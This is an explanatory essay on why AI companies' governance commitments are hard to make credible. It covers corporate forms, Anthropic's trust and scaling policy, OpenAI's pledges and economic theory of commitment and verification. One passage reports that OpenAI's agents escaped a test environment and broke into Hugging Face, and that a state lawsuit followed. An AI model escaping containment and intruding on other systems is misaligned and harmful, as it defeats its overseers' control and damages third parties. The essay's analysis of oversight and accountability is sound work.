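# Why AI companies' binding governance commitments are hard to make credible

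## What promises have AI companies made about how they govern themselves?

A governance commitment is a stated rule about how an organisation will decide or act in future. AI companies have made many. Anthropic, which develops Claude, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, both warn that their technology could do great harm. They have promised to hold back dangerous models, bring certain decisions to specified people, and let someone other than investors choose directors. Most of these promises were voluntary, so their worth depends on what the company promised and in what kind of document.

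Some commitments concern conduct. The company promises to do something, or not to do it, if a stated condition is met, as when Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development if its safeguards lagged behind its models. Other commitments concern procedure. A rule that the board must approve policy changes, for example, specifies who decides but leaves the decision open. Anthropic's commitment to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and share it with its board, which appears on a web page listing its voluntary commitments, is also procedural. Commitments about structure determine who holds power, usually by specifying who appoints the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, describes an independent trust that can elect a majority of its board.

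Outsiders can often check a promise about a company's structure by reading a filing. To check a promise about conduct, they usually need to know what happened inside the company, and often have to judge whether the condition that triggers the promise was ever met.

### Who runs an AI company, and for whom

Anthropic, like many large US companies, is a Delaware corporation. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the corporation's business or directs those who do. Stockholders normally elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty for someone else's benefit. In an ordinary company, that mostly means the stockholders' financial benefit.

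In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the duty with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered far more than the directors' advisers estimated the company was worth. According to Gadinis, the directors would therefore have breached their duty by refusing the offer, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum.

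A public benefit corporation (PBC) is meant to loosen that constraint. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' interests with a stated public purpose and, in Delaware, with the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are both PBCs. But directors only have to balance these interests, and there is no agreed measure of benefit to humanity to weigh against profit. Anthropic writes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that PBC status gives its board "legal latitude", and the form does seem to protect directors who put safety ahead of profit more than it compels them to do so.

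OpenAI's PBC is also controlled by a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. A charity has no stockholders, so the Foundation's directors owe their duty to its mission of ensuring that AI benefits all of humanity. State attorneys general can act if a charity strays from its mission. The arrangement works best if the people on the two boards have different loyalties. According to the critics' website *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board.

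Many of the promises about conduct appear in frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from their most capable models. These frameworks usually rely on if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated capability. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The RSP's thresholds now cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in key fields such as AI development.

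### From press statement to statute

The same promise can have very different legal effects in a press statement and in a company's founding document, depending on who can change the text and who can go to court if the company ignores it. The table lists the instruments roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Instrument | Who can change it | Who can sue over a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | The speaker, at any time | Usually nobody over the promise itself; the state or investors if it misled people |
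| Company policy | Management, or the board if the policy says so | As for a public statement, unless a law makes the policy binding |
| Board resolution | The board, by a later vote | Stockholders, if the directors breached their duties |
| Bylaws | Stockholders, and usually the board as well | Stockholders and directors |
| Certificate of incorporation | The board and a majority of the shares, acting together | Stockholders, in some cases only above a minimum holding |
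| Contract or trust | The parties, or whoever the trust agreement names | The parties, or whoever the trust agreement or trust law allows |
| Agreement with a state official | The company and the official, acting together | The official |
| Statute | The legislature | Whoever the statute names, often only a public official |

When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a public statement that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The form of the statement does not prevent him from withdrawing it.

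Public statements do carry some legal risk. California sued OpenAI the same month, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during such tests while it ignored or missed signs of escape. An OpenAI spokesperson replied in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. The deception claim also fits a false account of current practice better than a sincere plan that a company later drops.

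The standard example of a company policy is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which the company calls "our voluntary safety policy" and revised in February 2026. Since December 2025, Anthropic has also published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53, California's AI safety law. The two frameworks overlap in subject but differ in legal weight.

A **board resolution** is a recorded vote of the directors. Boards commonly use resolutions to set up committees and can usually change a committee's remit with another resolution. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

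**Bylaws** are a corporation's standing internal rules on matters such as meetings and the powers of officers. Under the Delaware Code, they may not conflict with the law or the certificate of incorporation. Stockholders can amend them, and in most companies the board can too, as the online legal casebook H2O's *DGCL Sec. 109* explains. An AI company could put a real commitment in its bylaws. The Delaware Code lets a PBC use them to require that it publish its periodic report on the public benefit or obtain outside certification. By default, it owes that report only to its stockholders, every two years.

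Anthropic states its public purpose in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term. The certificate is harder to change than the bylaws, since the board must propose an amendment and holders of a majority of the outstanding shares must approve it. However, H2O's *DGCL Sec. 242* warns that a certificate is not a "forever" contract.

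Stockholders need a minimum stake to sue over a PBC's duty to balance. The Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023) sets it at 2% of the shares or, for a company on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Investors valued Anthropic at roughly $2 trillion after its first day of trading. At that valuation, 2% would be $40 billion, so the listing lowered the minimum to $2 million. People who own no shares still cannot bring this suit, although the company's stated purpose is to benefit humanity.

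**Contract or trust.** From this point in the ranking, the company's board and stockholders may no longer be able to change the terms by themselves. The best-known AI example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the company's directors. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust agreement is not public, which makes its terms hard for outsiders to assess.

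OpenAI reached an agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, when it reorganised in October 2025. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said that his office had secured concessions to keep charitable assets for their intended purpose and to prioritise safety. OpenAI cannot change those terms alone, but their effect depends on whether the attorney general's office chooses to enforce them.

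A company can lobby to change a statute but cannot amend it itself. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claims that OpenAI may have violated the law by releasing models without risk assessments it had committed to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Only the attorney general can seek the law's penalties in court.

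### Why a model's "constitution" is something else

Anthropic's Claude's Constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how a model should behave, and the companies use them in training. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) explains that developers may use such a text to generate training data, place it in the model's reasoning, or score the model's answers against it. Their names make these documents easy to confuse with the governance rules above, which apply to the people who run the company. If Claude gives a dishonest answer, it departs from its constitution, but Anthropic's directors have not necessarily broken any rule about how they make decisions.

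Critics doubt that anyone could hold Anthropic to the statements about its intentions in Claude's Constitution. In *Examining Constitutional AI*, Skeadas, Levine and colleagues describe the document as an alignment tool, used to shape the model's behaviour, and not as a source of legal liability. They compare it unfavourably with Meta's system, in which users can appeal certain decisions to an Oversight Board and the company must respond publicly to the board's recommendations within 30 days. Anthropic has published no equivalent. McMullan and Frazier also note that no independent body settles disputes over what a model constitution means.

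In a February 2026 dispute, the US Department of Defense demanded to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop two contractual limits, on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, observes that Anthropic's constitution for Claude played no part, since the company had said that models for the military would not necessarily be trained on it.

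### Three ways out of a promise

A company that no longer wants to keep a commitment can break it, reinterpret it or amend it lawfully.

A company breaks a commitment when it violates the terms while they are still in force. The Midas Project accuses OpenAI of doing this, and evidence could in principle settle the accusation by showing whether OpenAI published the assessments.

Reinterpretation is harder to establish. Abiri writes that OpenAI spent two years insisting that advertising was incompatible with trustworthy AI, then announced personalised advertisements in January 2026. But in the 2024 remark that Abiri cites, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising "a last resort", which did not rule it out.

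Amodei's pledge to "pace" AI systems is somewhat vague in the same way. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's October filing as saying that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators even if other companies didn't, but would slow frontier development only if the whole industry did. Amodei's November statement contains no such condition. The two are compatible if he meant that Anthropic would take care over its own releases and the filing was about the speed of the whole field, but an outsider cannot tell from the word "pace" alone.

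A company can lawfully amend a commitment without breaching it. Anthropic's 2021 certificate of incorporation stated that the company's purpose was to develop AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison (2026) found that every later version up to 2024 used the phrase "for the long term benefit of humanity" instead. He compared certificates that Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher, had obtained from the state of Delaware and shared online.

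## When does an organisation keep a promise that has become costly?

A company's commitment is credible if others have reason to expect the company to keep it even when it would be easier to break, such as when a rival is about to release a stronger model and the promised safeguards aren't ready. Outsiders learn little from watching a company keep a promise it has no reason to break. Economists developed most of the theory in studies of house sales, monetary policy and royal debts, long before anyone applied it to AI.

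### Giving up one's own options

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) imagines a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If he just says he won't go higher, the seller won't believe him, because she knows he would still gain by paying $19,000. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he loses $5,000 if he does. Paying $19,000 would now leave him $4,000 worse off than not buying the house. Once the seller has seen proof of the bet, she can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

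Schelling's buyer gains by giving up an option. He wants a lower price from a seller, whereas an AI company that makes a safety promise usually wants to reassure people. But the company has the same difficulty, because people have little reason to believe its promise as long as everyone can see that it would do better by breaking it.

Schelling also found a weakness in the bet. The third party collects nothing if the buyer pays $16,000 or walks away, so he would gain by accepting even a modest sum from the seller to cancel it. The buyer could guard against this by betting with so many people that bringing them all into the negotiation would be too expensive, or with a firm whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. The same weakness affects any corporate promise that a friendly party can waive.

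Someone can also stake his reputation instead of money. Schelling points out that this works only if others will know both what he promised and what he did. A buyer who has sworn in public never to exceed $16,000 loses no reputation by paying $18,000 in secret. The online teaching text *Strategic moves and commitment* gives the general condition that an effective commitment must be observable and irreversible. Companies can reverse nearly all of their promises, so in practice it matters how much they would lose by doing so.

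### Why a sincere plan may not last

Schelling's buyer and seller want opposite things. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a well-meaning promisor, who wants what everyone else wants, can also struggle to make its promises credible.

"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody lived. The government announces that it will build no dams or levees, and people would stay away if they believed this. But they can foresee that once the houses exist, the government's best choice will be to protect them. So people build, and the army's engineers later put up the levees. This problem is called time inconsistency, because refusing protection was the best policy to announce beforehand but was no longer the best policy to follow once the houses were there. The government's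 aims never changed, and it need not have lied.

Patents raise the same difficulty. After someone has invented a product, the public would gain most if everyone could copy it freely, but inventors who expect free copying have less reason to invent. The problem can arise even without conflicting interests. According to Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, Kydland and Prescott's result was surprising because it holds even when all households are identical.

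Until 1977, as *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* explains, the case for rules suffered from an apparently decisive reply. A policymaker with a free hand could always choose whatever a good rule would have required, so the free hand seemed at least as good as the rule. Kydland and Prescott answered with a model of inflation and unemployment:

u = uₙ + λ(xₑ − x)

Here u is unemployment, uₙ is its natural rate, x is actual inflation, xₑ is expected inflation, and λ is a positive constant. A government can push unemployment below the natural rate only by producing more inflation than people expected. But people who understand that the government is tempted to do this expect the inflation from the start. On average, xₑ equals x, so unemployment stays at uₙ while inflation is higher. A government with no power to inflate would have had the same unemployment with stable prices.

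A company's safety promise might persuade an engineer to take a job, or a legislature to hold off regulating. Once the engineer has moved and the legislative session has ended, the company has already gained much of what the promise could bring it, but the sacrifices needed to keep the promise are still to come. Directors who made the promise sincerely may then break it if that looks best at the time. If engineers and legislators foresee this, they will discount the promise when the company makes it, even if the company would have kept its word.

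Leaders who care enough about keeping promises can keep a costly one for as long as they stay in charge. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a professor of political economy, compares Anthropic's position to that of Frederick the Great of Prussia. Frederick believed in religious tolerance and the abolition of torture, but no structure bound his successors to his values. A public listing or a change of chief executive could likewise pass control of a company to people who are not bound by its previous leaders' values.

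### How lenders came to trust the English Crown

The best-known historical case is England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced King James II with William and Mary. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) argue that a ruler can make promises believable by building a record of responsible behaviour or by accepting constraints that rule out breaking those promises. They think the record alone has very rarely been enough, because the expense of government, and especially of war, eventually pushed rulers to break their agreements.

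Before 1688, the Stuart kings sometimes broke their promises to lenders. In 1617 James I raised nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. When the year ended he paid the interest, refused to repay the principal, and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. He then paid no interest for several years. In 1624 the Crown cut the rate to 8% on its own authority, and the lenders did not get their money back until 1628. The Crown wanted to borrow again, so concern for its reputation should have restrained it. According to North and Weingast, that concern does not restrain a ruler whose survival is at stake, because future loans are worth little to someone who may lose the throne before receiving them.

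After 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of a loan. It also lost most of its ways to bypass Parliament, including its independent sources of revenue and its power to dismiss judges who ruled against it. Parliament represented people with wealth, so those who would lose from a default could now veto one. The Bank of England, formed by the government's lenders in 1694, was a further restraint. It managed the government's loan accounts and would have had to stop payment if the government stopped paying interest, so defaulting on old loans would have made it hard for the government to use the money from a current one.

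Crown and Parliament could still agree to change the terms in a crisis, but the Crown could no longer change them alone.

North and Weingast call the settlement self-enforcing, meaning that the main parties had their own reasons to abide by it. Parliament's side had already dethroned Charles I and James II, so a third removal was easy to imagine. In return for the limits on his power, William received enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France. Parliament could not simply behave as the Crown had, because only the Crown could propose new spending and the courts were independent of both.

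Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on the government's long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to between 6% and 8% at the end of the decade, and to 3% in the 1730s. North and Weingast infer that lenders had come to see the government as a much safer borrower.

The main objection comes from *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2006), which found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of wars and instability. British rates also moved together with Dutch ones, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run. Other critics argue that the important reforms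 came gradually, before 1688.

Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, defends the idea that 1688 was a turning point but changes the explanation. He stresses that Parliament began to grant taxes for short periods. James II had received most of his revenue for life, whereas William at first received the customs duties for only six months at a time. To measure how much this mattered, Cox takes the revenue T that Parliament could let lapse in n years, discounts it at a rate r, and divides by total revenue, which includes the permanent part P:

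T(1 + r)⁻ⁿ / (P + T)

William and Mary had about £2.9 million a year, of which Cox counts roughly £0.7 million as permanent. The other £2.2 million, discounted by one year at 10%, comes to about £2 million, or 69% of the total. For James II the share was 7%. Tax receipts averaged £1.53 million a year from 1665 to 1685. They had more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700.

Sussman and Yafeh's work makes the claim that lenders quickly rewarded the new constitution look weak, and the war with France would have driven up taxes and borrowing in any case. The account of what restrained the Crown holds up better. Cox adds that Parliament's audits of royal spending would have been wasted without a credible way to punish the abuses they uncovered, a point that applies well beyond the seventeenth century.

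The Crown's creditors could refuse to lend it money it needed, but most of the people whom a dangerous AI model could harm supply its developer with nothing it would miss. *The Enlightened Absolutists* suggests that believable constraints could still benefit a company by winning it more trust and better researchers. That seems plausible for researchers, who are scarce and can leave, but it is less clear how the general public would exert the same pressure.

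### What people can see and what they can prove

Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies agreements, distinguishes between observable and verifiable breaches. A breach is observable if others can notice it, and verifiable if they can prove it to a third party such as a court or auditor.

Suppose a company promises "adequate" safety testing before each release, then gives its engineers four days for work that they think needs four weeks. The engineers can see the breach, but it would be hard to prove, because a judge would have to decide what "adequate" required and the company could probably find an expert to defend four days. If the company had instead promised to publish its test results before release, anyone could check whether it had kept the promise by comparing the publication and release dates.

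Staff can resign and customers can leave if they see, or come to believe, that the company has broken a commitment, but a court needs proof. If outsiders can neither notice a breach nor prove one, they can rely only on the company's goodwill.

This makes such promises difficult to word. A promise that uses a word like "safe" captures what people care about but is hard to verify. A date or a number of testing hours is easy to check but may miss the point, since a company can fill its quota of hours with poor tests. Kydland and Prescott favoured simple rules that the public can easily understand, so that any departure is obvious.

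### A simple test

Let G be the company's gain from escaping the promise, p the chance that someone proves a breach, L the loss the company then suffers, and A the burden of amending the promise openly. L might include damages, lost customers or a statutory penalty. A includes whatever the company must do to get the necessary consent, and the embarrassment of announcing the change.

A company that cares only about expected gains will keep the promise only if G is smaller than both pL and A. If G exceeds either one, the company will amend the promise if A is lower than pL and break it otherwise.

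The figures in this table are invented. In every row, the company would gain $2 billion by escaping its commitment and lose $3 billion if someone proved a breach.

| Chance of proof (p) | Expected loss from a breach (pL) | Cost of amending (A) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1.5 billion | $3 billion | The company breaks the promise |
| 0.8 | $2.4 billion | $3 billion | The company keeps the promise |
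| 0.8 | $2.4 billion | $0.5 billion | The company amends the promise |
| 0.5 | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion | The company amends the promise |

When amendment is expensive, the company starts to keep the promise once p exceeds two-thirds (G/L). If amendment costs only $0.5 billion, raising p does not make the company keep it. Better monitoring would make the company more likely to drop the promise openly, which is more honest than a hidden breach but gives no more protection to anyone who relied on the promise. Strict amendment rules also fail on their own, because the company can leave the text unchanged and ignore it if a breach is unlikely to be proven.

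The test also applies to Schelling's house buyer. His $5,000 forfeit is a large L, and p is close to 1 if everyone can see the sale price. But A is only the modest sum needed to buy off the third party, so the commitment is much weaker than it looks.

G is unlikely to stay fixed. If a commercial opportunity grows until G is $4 billion, the promise in the table fails even when proof is certain, because L is only $3 billion. As with the king at war, a company's promise can survive years of ordinary pressure and then fail on the occasion for which people wanted it.

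The test leaves out several complications. Nobody, including the company, knows p or L very precisely. Suspicion can damage a reputation without proof, so the expected loss from a breach may be higher than pL. A company may also gain less from amending a promise than from breaching it secretly, because an amendment alerts rivals. Vague wording is the easiest complication to include, because it lowers p by letting a company reinterpret the promise.

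### When the gain depends on a rival

How much an AI company gains by getting out of a promise often depends on what its competitors do. For example, two companies might each have to decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to pause development or race ahead. The table shows one company's payoffs in invented units, and its rival's payoffs are the same.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
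|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | 4 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 3 | 2 |

Both do best if both pause. A company that pauses alone loses the market and gets nothing for its restraint.

If the rival pauses with probability q, pausing yields 4q on average and racing yields 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Pausing is therefore better only if 4q is greater than 2 + q, which means q must be above two-thirds. At q = 0.6, pausing yields 2.4 and racing yields 2.6. So a company that would like both to pause, and thinks its rival probably will, can still have good reason to race.

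In this version, a believable promise is very valuable. If one company visibly binds itself to pause, its rival gets 4 for pausing and 3 for racing, so it will pause too. But the rival won't pause if it considers the promise only 60% reliable, because it would get 0 if it paused and the promise was broken.

Now suppose that racing against a company that has paused yields 5 instead of 3. Racing then yields 2 + 3q on average, which exceeds the 4q from pausing by 2 − q. Since q is at most 1, racing is always better by at least 1 unit, even if the rival is certain to pause. In a single round, no assurance about the rival is enough to make pausing the better choice, and a company that binds itself to pause only lets its rival get 5 by racing. Anthropic made a collective-action argument of broadly this kind when it dropped its promise to pause.

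The choice between 3 and 5 depends on what one believes about AI. Someone who expects a lead to bring lasting dominance will choose 5 or more, while someone who thinks a reckless developer could cause a disaster that also harms its owners might choose a figure below 3. People who agree on the theory can therefore disagree about whether a company should bind itself when its rivals do not.

Penalties can change the second game. Suppose any company that races incurs a penalty F. If F is above 1, racing against a pausing rival yields less than the 4 a company gets when both pause, so a company that is sure its rival will pause will do the same. If F is above 2, pausing is best whatever the rival does. These thresholds assume that racing will certainly be proved. If the chance of proof is 50%, the penalties have to be twice as large.

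Repetition can also help. Suppose the companies play the second game repeatedly, and each pauses until the other races, then races for ever. A company that races first gains 1 unit immediately (5 instead of 4) but loses 2 units in every later round (2 instead of 4). Let d, between 0 and 1, be the value it places today on a unit in the next round. It will keep pausing as long as the immediate gain of 1 is no more than the present value of the later losses, 2d / (1 − d), so d must be at least one-third.

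That is a modest requirement, but it assumes that each company notices immediately when the other races. If detection takes two rounds, a company that cheats gains the extra unit twice before it is punished, and d must be at least about 0.58. d may also be lowest when a pause matters most, because a company, like a king who expects to lose his throne, has little reason to value the next round if it is close to bankruptcy or believes this year's leader will win permanently.

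### The case against binding

Companies have to write safety rules before they know which dangers will matter, so following those rules may cause harm. Suppose a company promises never to release a model without three months of testing, then finds a serious flaw in a model that millions of people already use. If the only good fix is a new model, keeping the promise would leave those people with the flaw for three months. Few people would want the company to keep its promise in that case, however large L and A were.

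Binding commitments can also produce deadlock. Schelling describes bargainers who commit themselves by letter, each before the other's letter arrives. If their positions conflict, neither can give way and there is no sale, although both would have preferred one. Similarly, two AI companies that each promised to pause only after the other had paused could both keep their word and race indefinitely.

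One reply is to commit to a procedure for making decisions rather than to a particular decision. After 1688 the Crown could still change the terms of its debts if Parliament agreed. *The Enlightened Absolutists* proposes a similar arrangement for Anthropic, in which an outside board of five to seven members could delay any deployment by 90 days for an independent review. In the case of the flawed model, such a board could choose not to delay the fix. But a procedure protects people only if those who run it want something different from what management wants. Parliament was a useful check on default because it represented the wealth holders who stood to lose from it.

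Another reply is to allow amendments but make them slow. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress could legislate economic rules that took effect only after two years, and that changing them should be difficult except in an emergency. Delay reduces G. Suppose the company that could gain $2 billion by escaping its promise, and could amend it for $0.5 billion, has an opportunity that loses half its value every six months. After six months' notice the gain would be $1 billion, still more than the cost of amending. After a year it would be $0.5 billion, and with any longer notice period the company would lose money by amending. It could still breach the promise and gain the full $2 billion at once, so p and L have to be high enough to deter that as well.

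Two years would be a very long notice period in AI. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy within two and a half years of first publishing it. A delay long enough to remove the temptation to change a rule might also leave a company following one that everyone agreed was obsolete, so Kydland and Prescott's exception for emergencies is very important.

But somebody has to decide what counts as an emergency. If the company decides, A falls almost to zero just when G is likely to be largest. The exception is safer if the decision is made by people who would bear some of the harm from its misuse.

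## How can an outsider check that a promise was kept?

A breach can be hard to prove when the promise is vague, or when the company controls the evidence or judges its own compliance. A promise is easy to check if it specifies a definite act and a date or quantity, the act leaves evidence that the company does not control, and someone else judges the result.

A promise to "invest heavily in safety" meets none of these conditions. Only the company knows how much it spent and can say what counts as "heavily."

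### From verifiable claims to outside auditors

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) is an early and detailed account of the problem. Many AI developers had published ethical principles, but outsiders had no good way to check whether the developers followed them. The paper, whose contributors included OpenAI staff, examines how developers could make verifiable claims, which evidence and argument can show to be more or less likely to be true. One aim was to let a developer confirm that its competitors were following best practice instead of cutting corners. Two companies that would each pause if they could trust the other lack this kind of confirmation.

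"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" proposed ten mechanisms for making AI developers' claims easier to verify. Some were institutional, such as third-party audits, payments to outsiders who find flaws, and shared reports of incidents. Others were technical, including audit trails (records of how developers built a system and what it did) and precise measurement of the computing power a project uses.

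Companies have since built some of this. Anthropic pays outsiders who find weaknesses in its safeguards, shares information about risks through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and has obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. British and American government institutes also test its models. These checks are useful but limited. For instance, a certificate for a management system is little evidence of whether a particular model is dangerous. Auditing has developed more slowly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) was still arguing for rigorous outside assessment of leading companies' safety and security practices.

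### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI promised in *Introducing Superalignment* to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, over the next four years. The promise was unusually concrete for a voluntary safety commitment because it specified a quantity, a period and a purpose.

The team that was supposed to use the computing power lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024) then cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that its allocation never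 came close to the promised 20%.

The accounts of refused requests are probably right, because several people gave them and Leike complained under his own name. But an outsider would have struggled to prove a breach. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023, it could have kept its promise by giving the researchers 5 units a year for four years, or nothing for three years and 20 units in the fourth. It had set no yearly schedule, so it arguably had until mid-2027 to deliver.

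The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured. If its total later grew to 1,000 units, the 20 units it owed would be 2% of what it had. The usage records that could show whether it kept the promise belong to OpenAI. A promise of 5 units each calendar year, certified by an outside accountant, would have required no more computing power and been much easier to check.

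### Pledges to governments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments included testing models before release, reporting publicly on what the models could do, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and graded all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over 50%. The average for securing model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

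A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence of the protection a company had promised, and the company may still have protected its weights. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, but outsiders then can't tell a company that protects its weights from one that doesn't. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose, in a form others can verify, how they meet each commitment. OpenAI's high score also measures disclosure, and it doesn't cover the 20% pledge, which was not one of the White House commitments.

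In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more signed later. They promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That promise was easy to check. About a year after the deadline, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counted 12 companies with frameworks like Anthropic's. On that count, at least eight of the 20 signatories had none.

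A company could also meet the deadline without publishing a complete plan. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft on the first day of the Paris summit. According to TechCrunch's *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (2025), the draft covered only unspecified future models and did not explain how xAI would choose and apply safeguards. The company promised a revised version within three months and missed that deadline.

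The Seoul signatories also made a much more serious promise, which was not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself. This is harder for an outsider to check than a deadline, because it requires knowing what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and even the developer may be unsure of that.

### Why capability thresholds are hard to verify

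Anthropic's RSP originally relied on thresholds of this kind. In February, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity" around the threshold for biological weapons. The models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests alone could not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to gather better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

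Anthropic applied stricter safeguards anyway, as a precaution. A less careful company could have used the same evidence to announce that it had not reached the threshold, and outsiders could not have proved it wrong. It would also have had a motive to do so. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic rewrote the policy partly because the old thresholds discouraged it from declaring that it had crossed them, since doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

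A numerical threshold can be just as hard to apply. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one way for the company to reach its threshold for automated AI research is for the pace of AI progress to double, so that two years' progress happens in one. If models normally improve 9-fold in a year, counting both additional computing power and better algorithms, they would have to improve 81-fold (9 × 9). AI's own contribution to research must also plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

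METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, spent months investigating how fast Anthropic was progressing. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's central estimate from November 2026 that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR was measuring capabilities, so its figures don't translate directly into Anthropic's 9-fold example. If they did, annual improvement could be anywhere from about 17-fold to 729-fold, a range that includes the 81-fold threshold.

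METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, from her reading of the report and the Responsible Scaling Policy, the threshold already seemed to have been crossed. Someone else could accept every number in the estimate and still disagree with her. Anthropic had revised the definition in July to exclude cases where AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

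In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's August 2026 report that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed an early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic considered it plausible that the speed-up exceeded 2. By Brinsa's account, METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A difference of 0.03 can determine whether a company announces that it has reached a limit of 2, even though that difference doesn't show how dangerous a model is.

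### What the checks in Anthropic's policy can reveal

Anthropic reports its models' dangers to the public mainly through regular risk reports. In each report, the company must describe what its models can do, its safeguards, and why it believes the benefits justify the risks. It must also disclose noteworthy departures from the practices described in the previous report, so readers can compare one report with the next.

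An outsider can easily see whether a report appeared on time and covered the required topics, but judging whether its conclusions are right is much harder. Anthropic's own experts write the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February 2026 report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used the models. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework" until independent review becomes routine.

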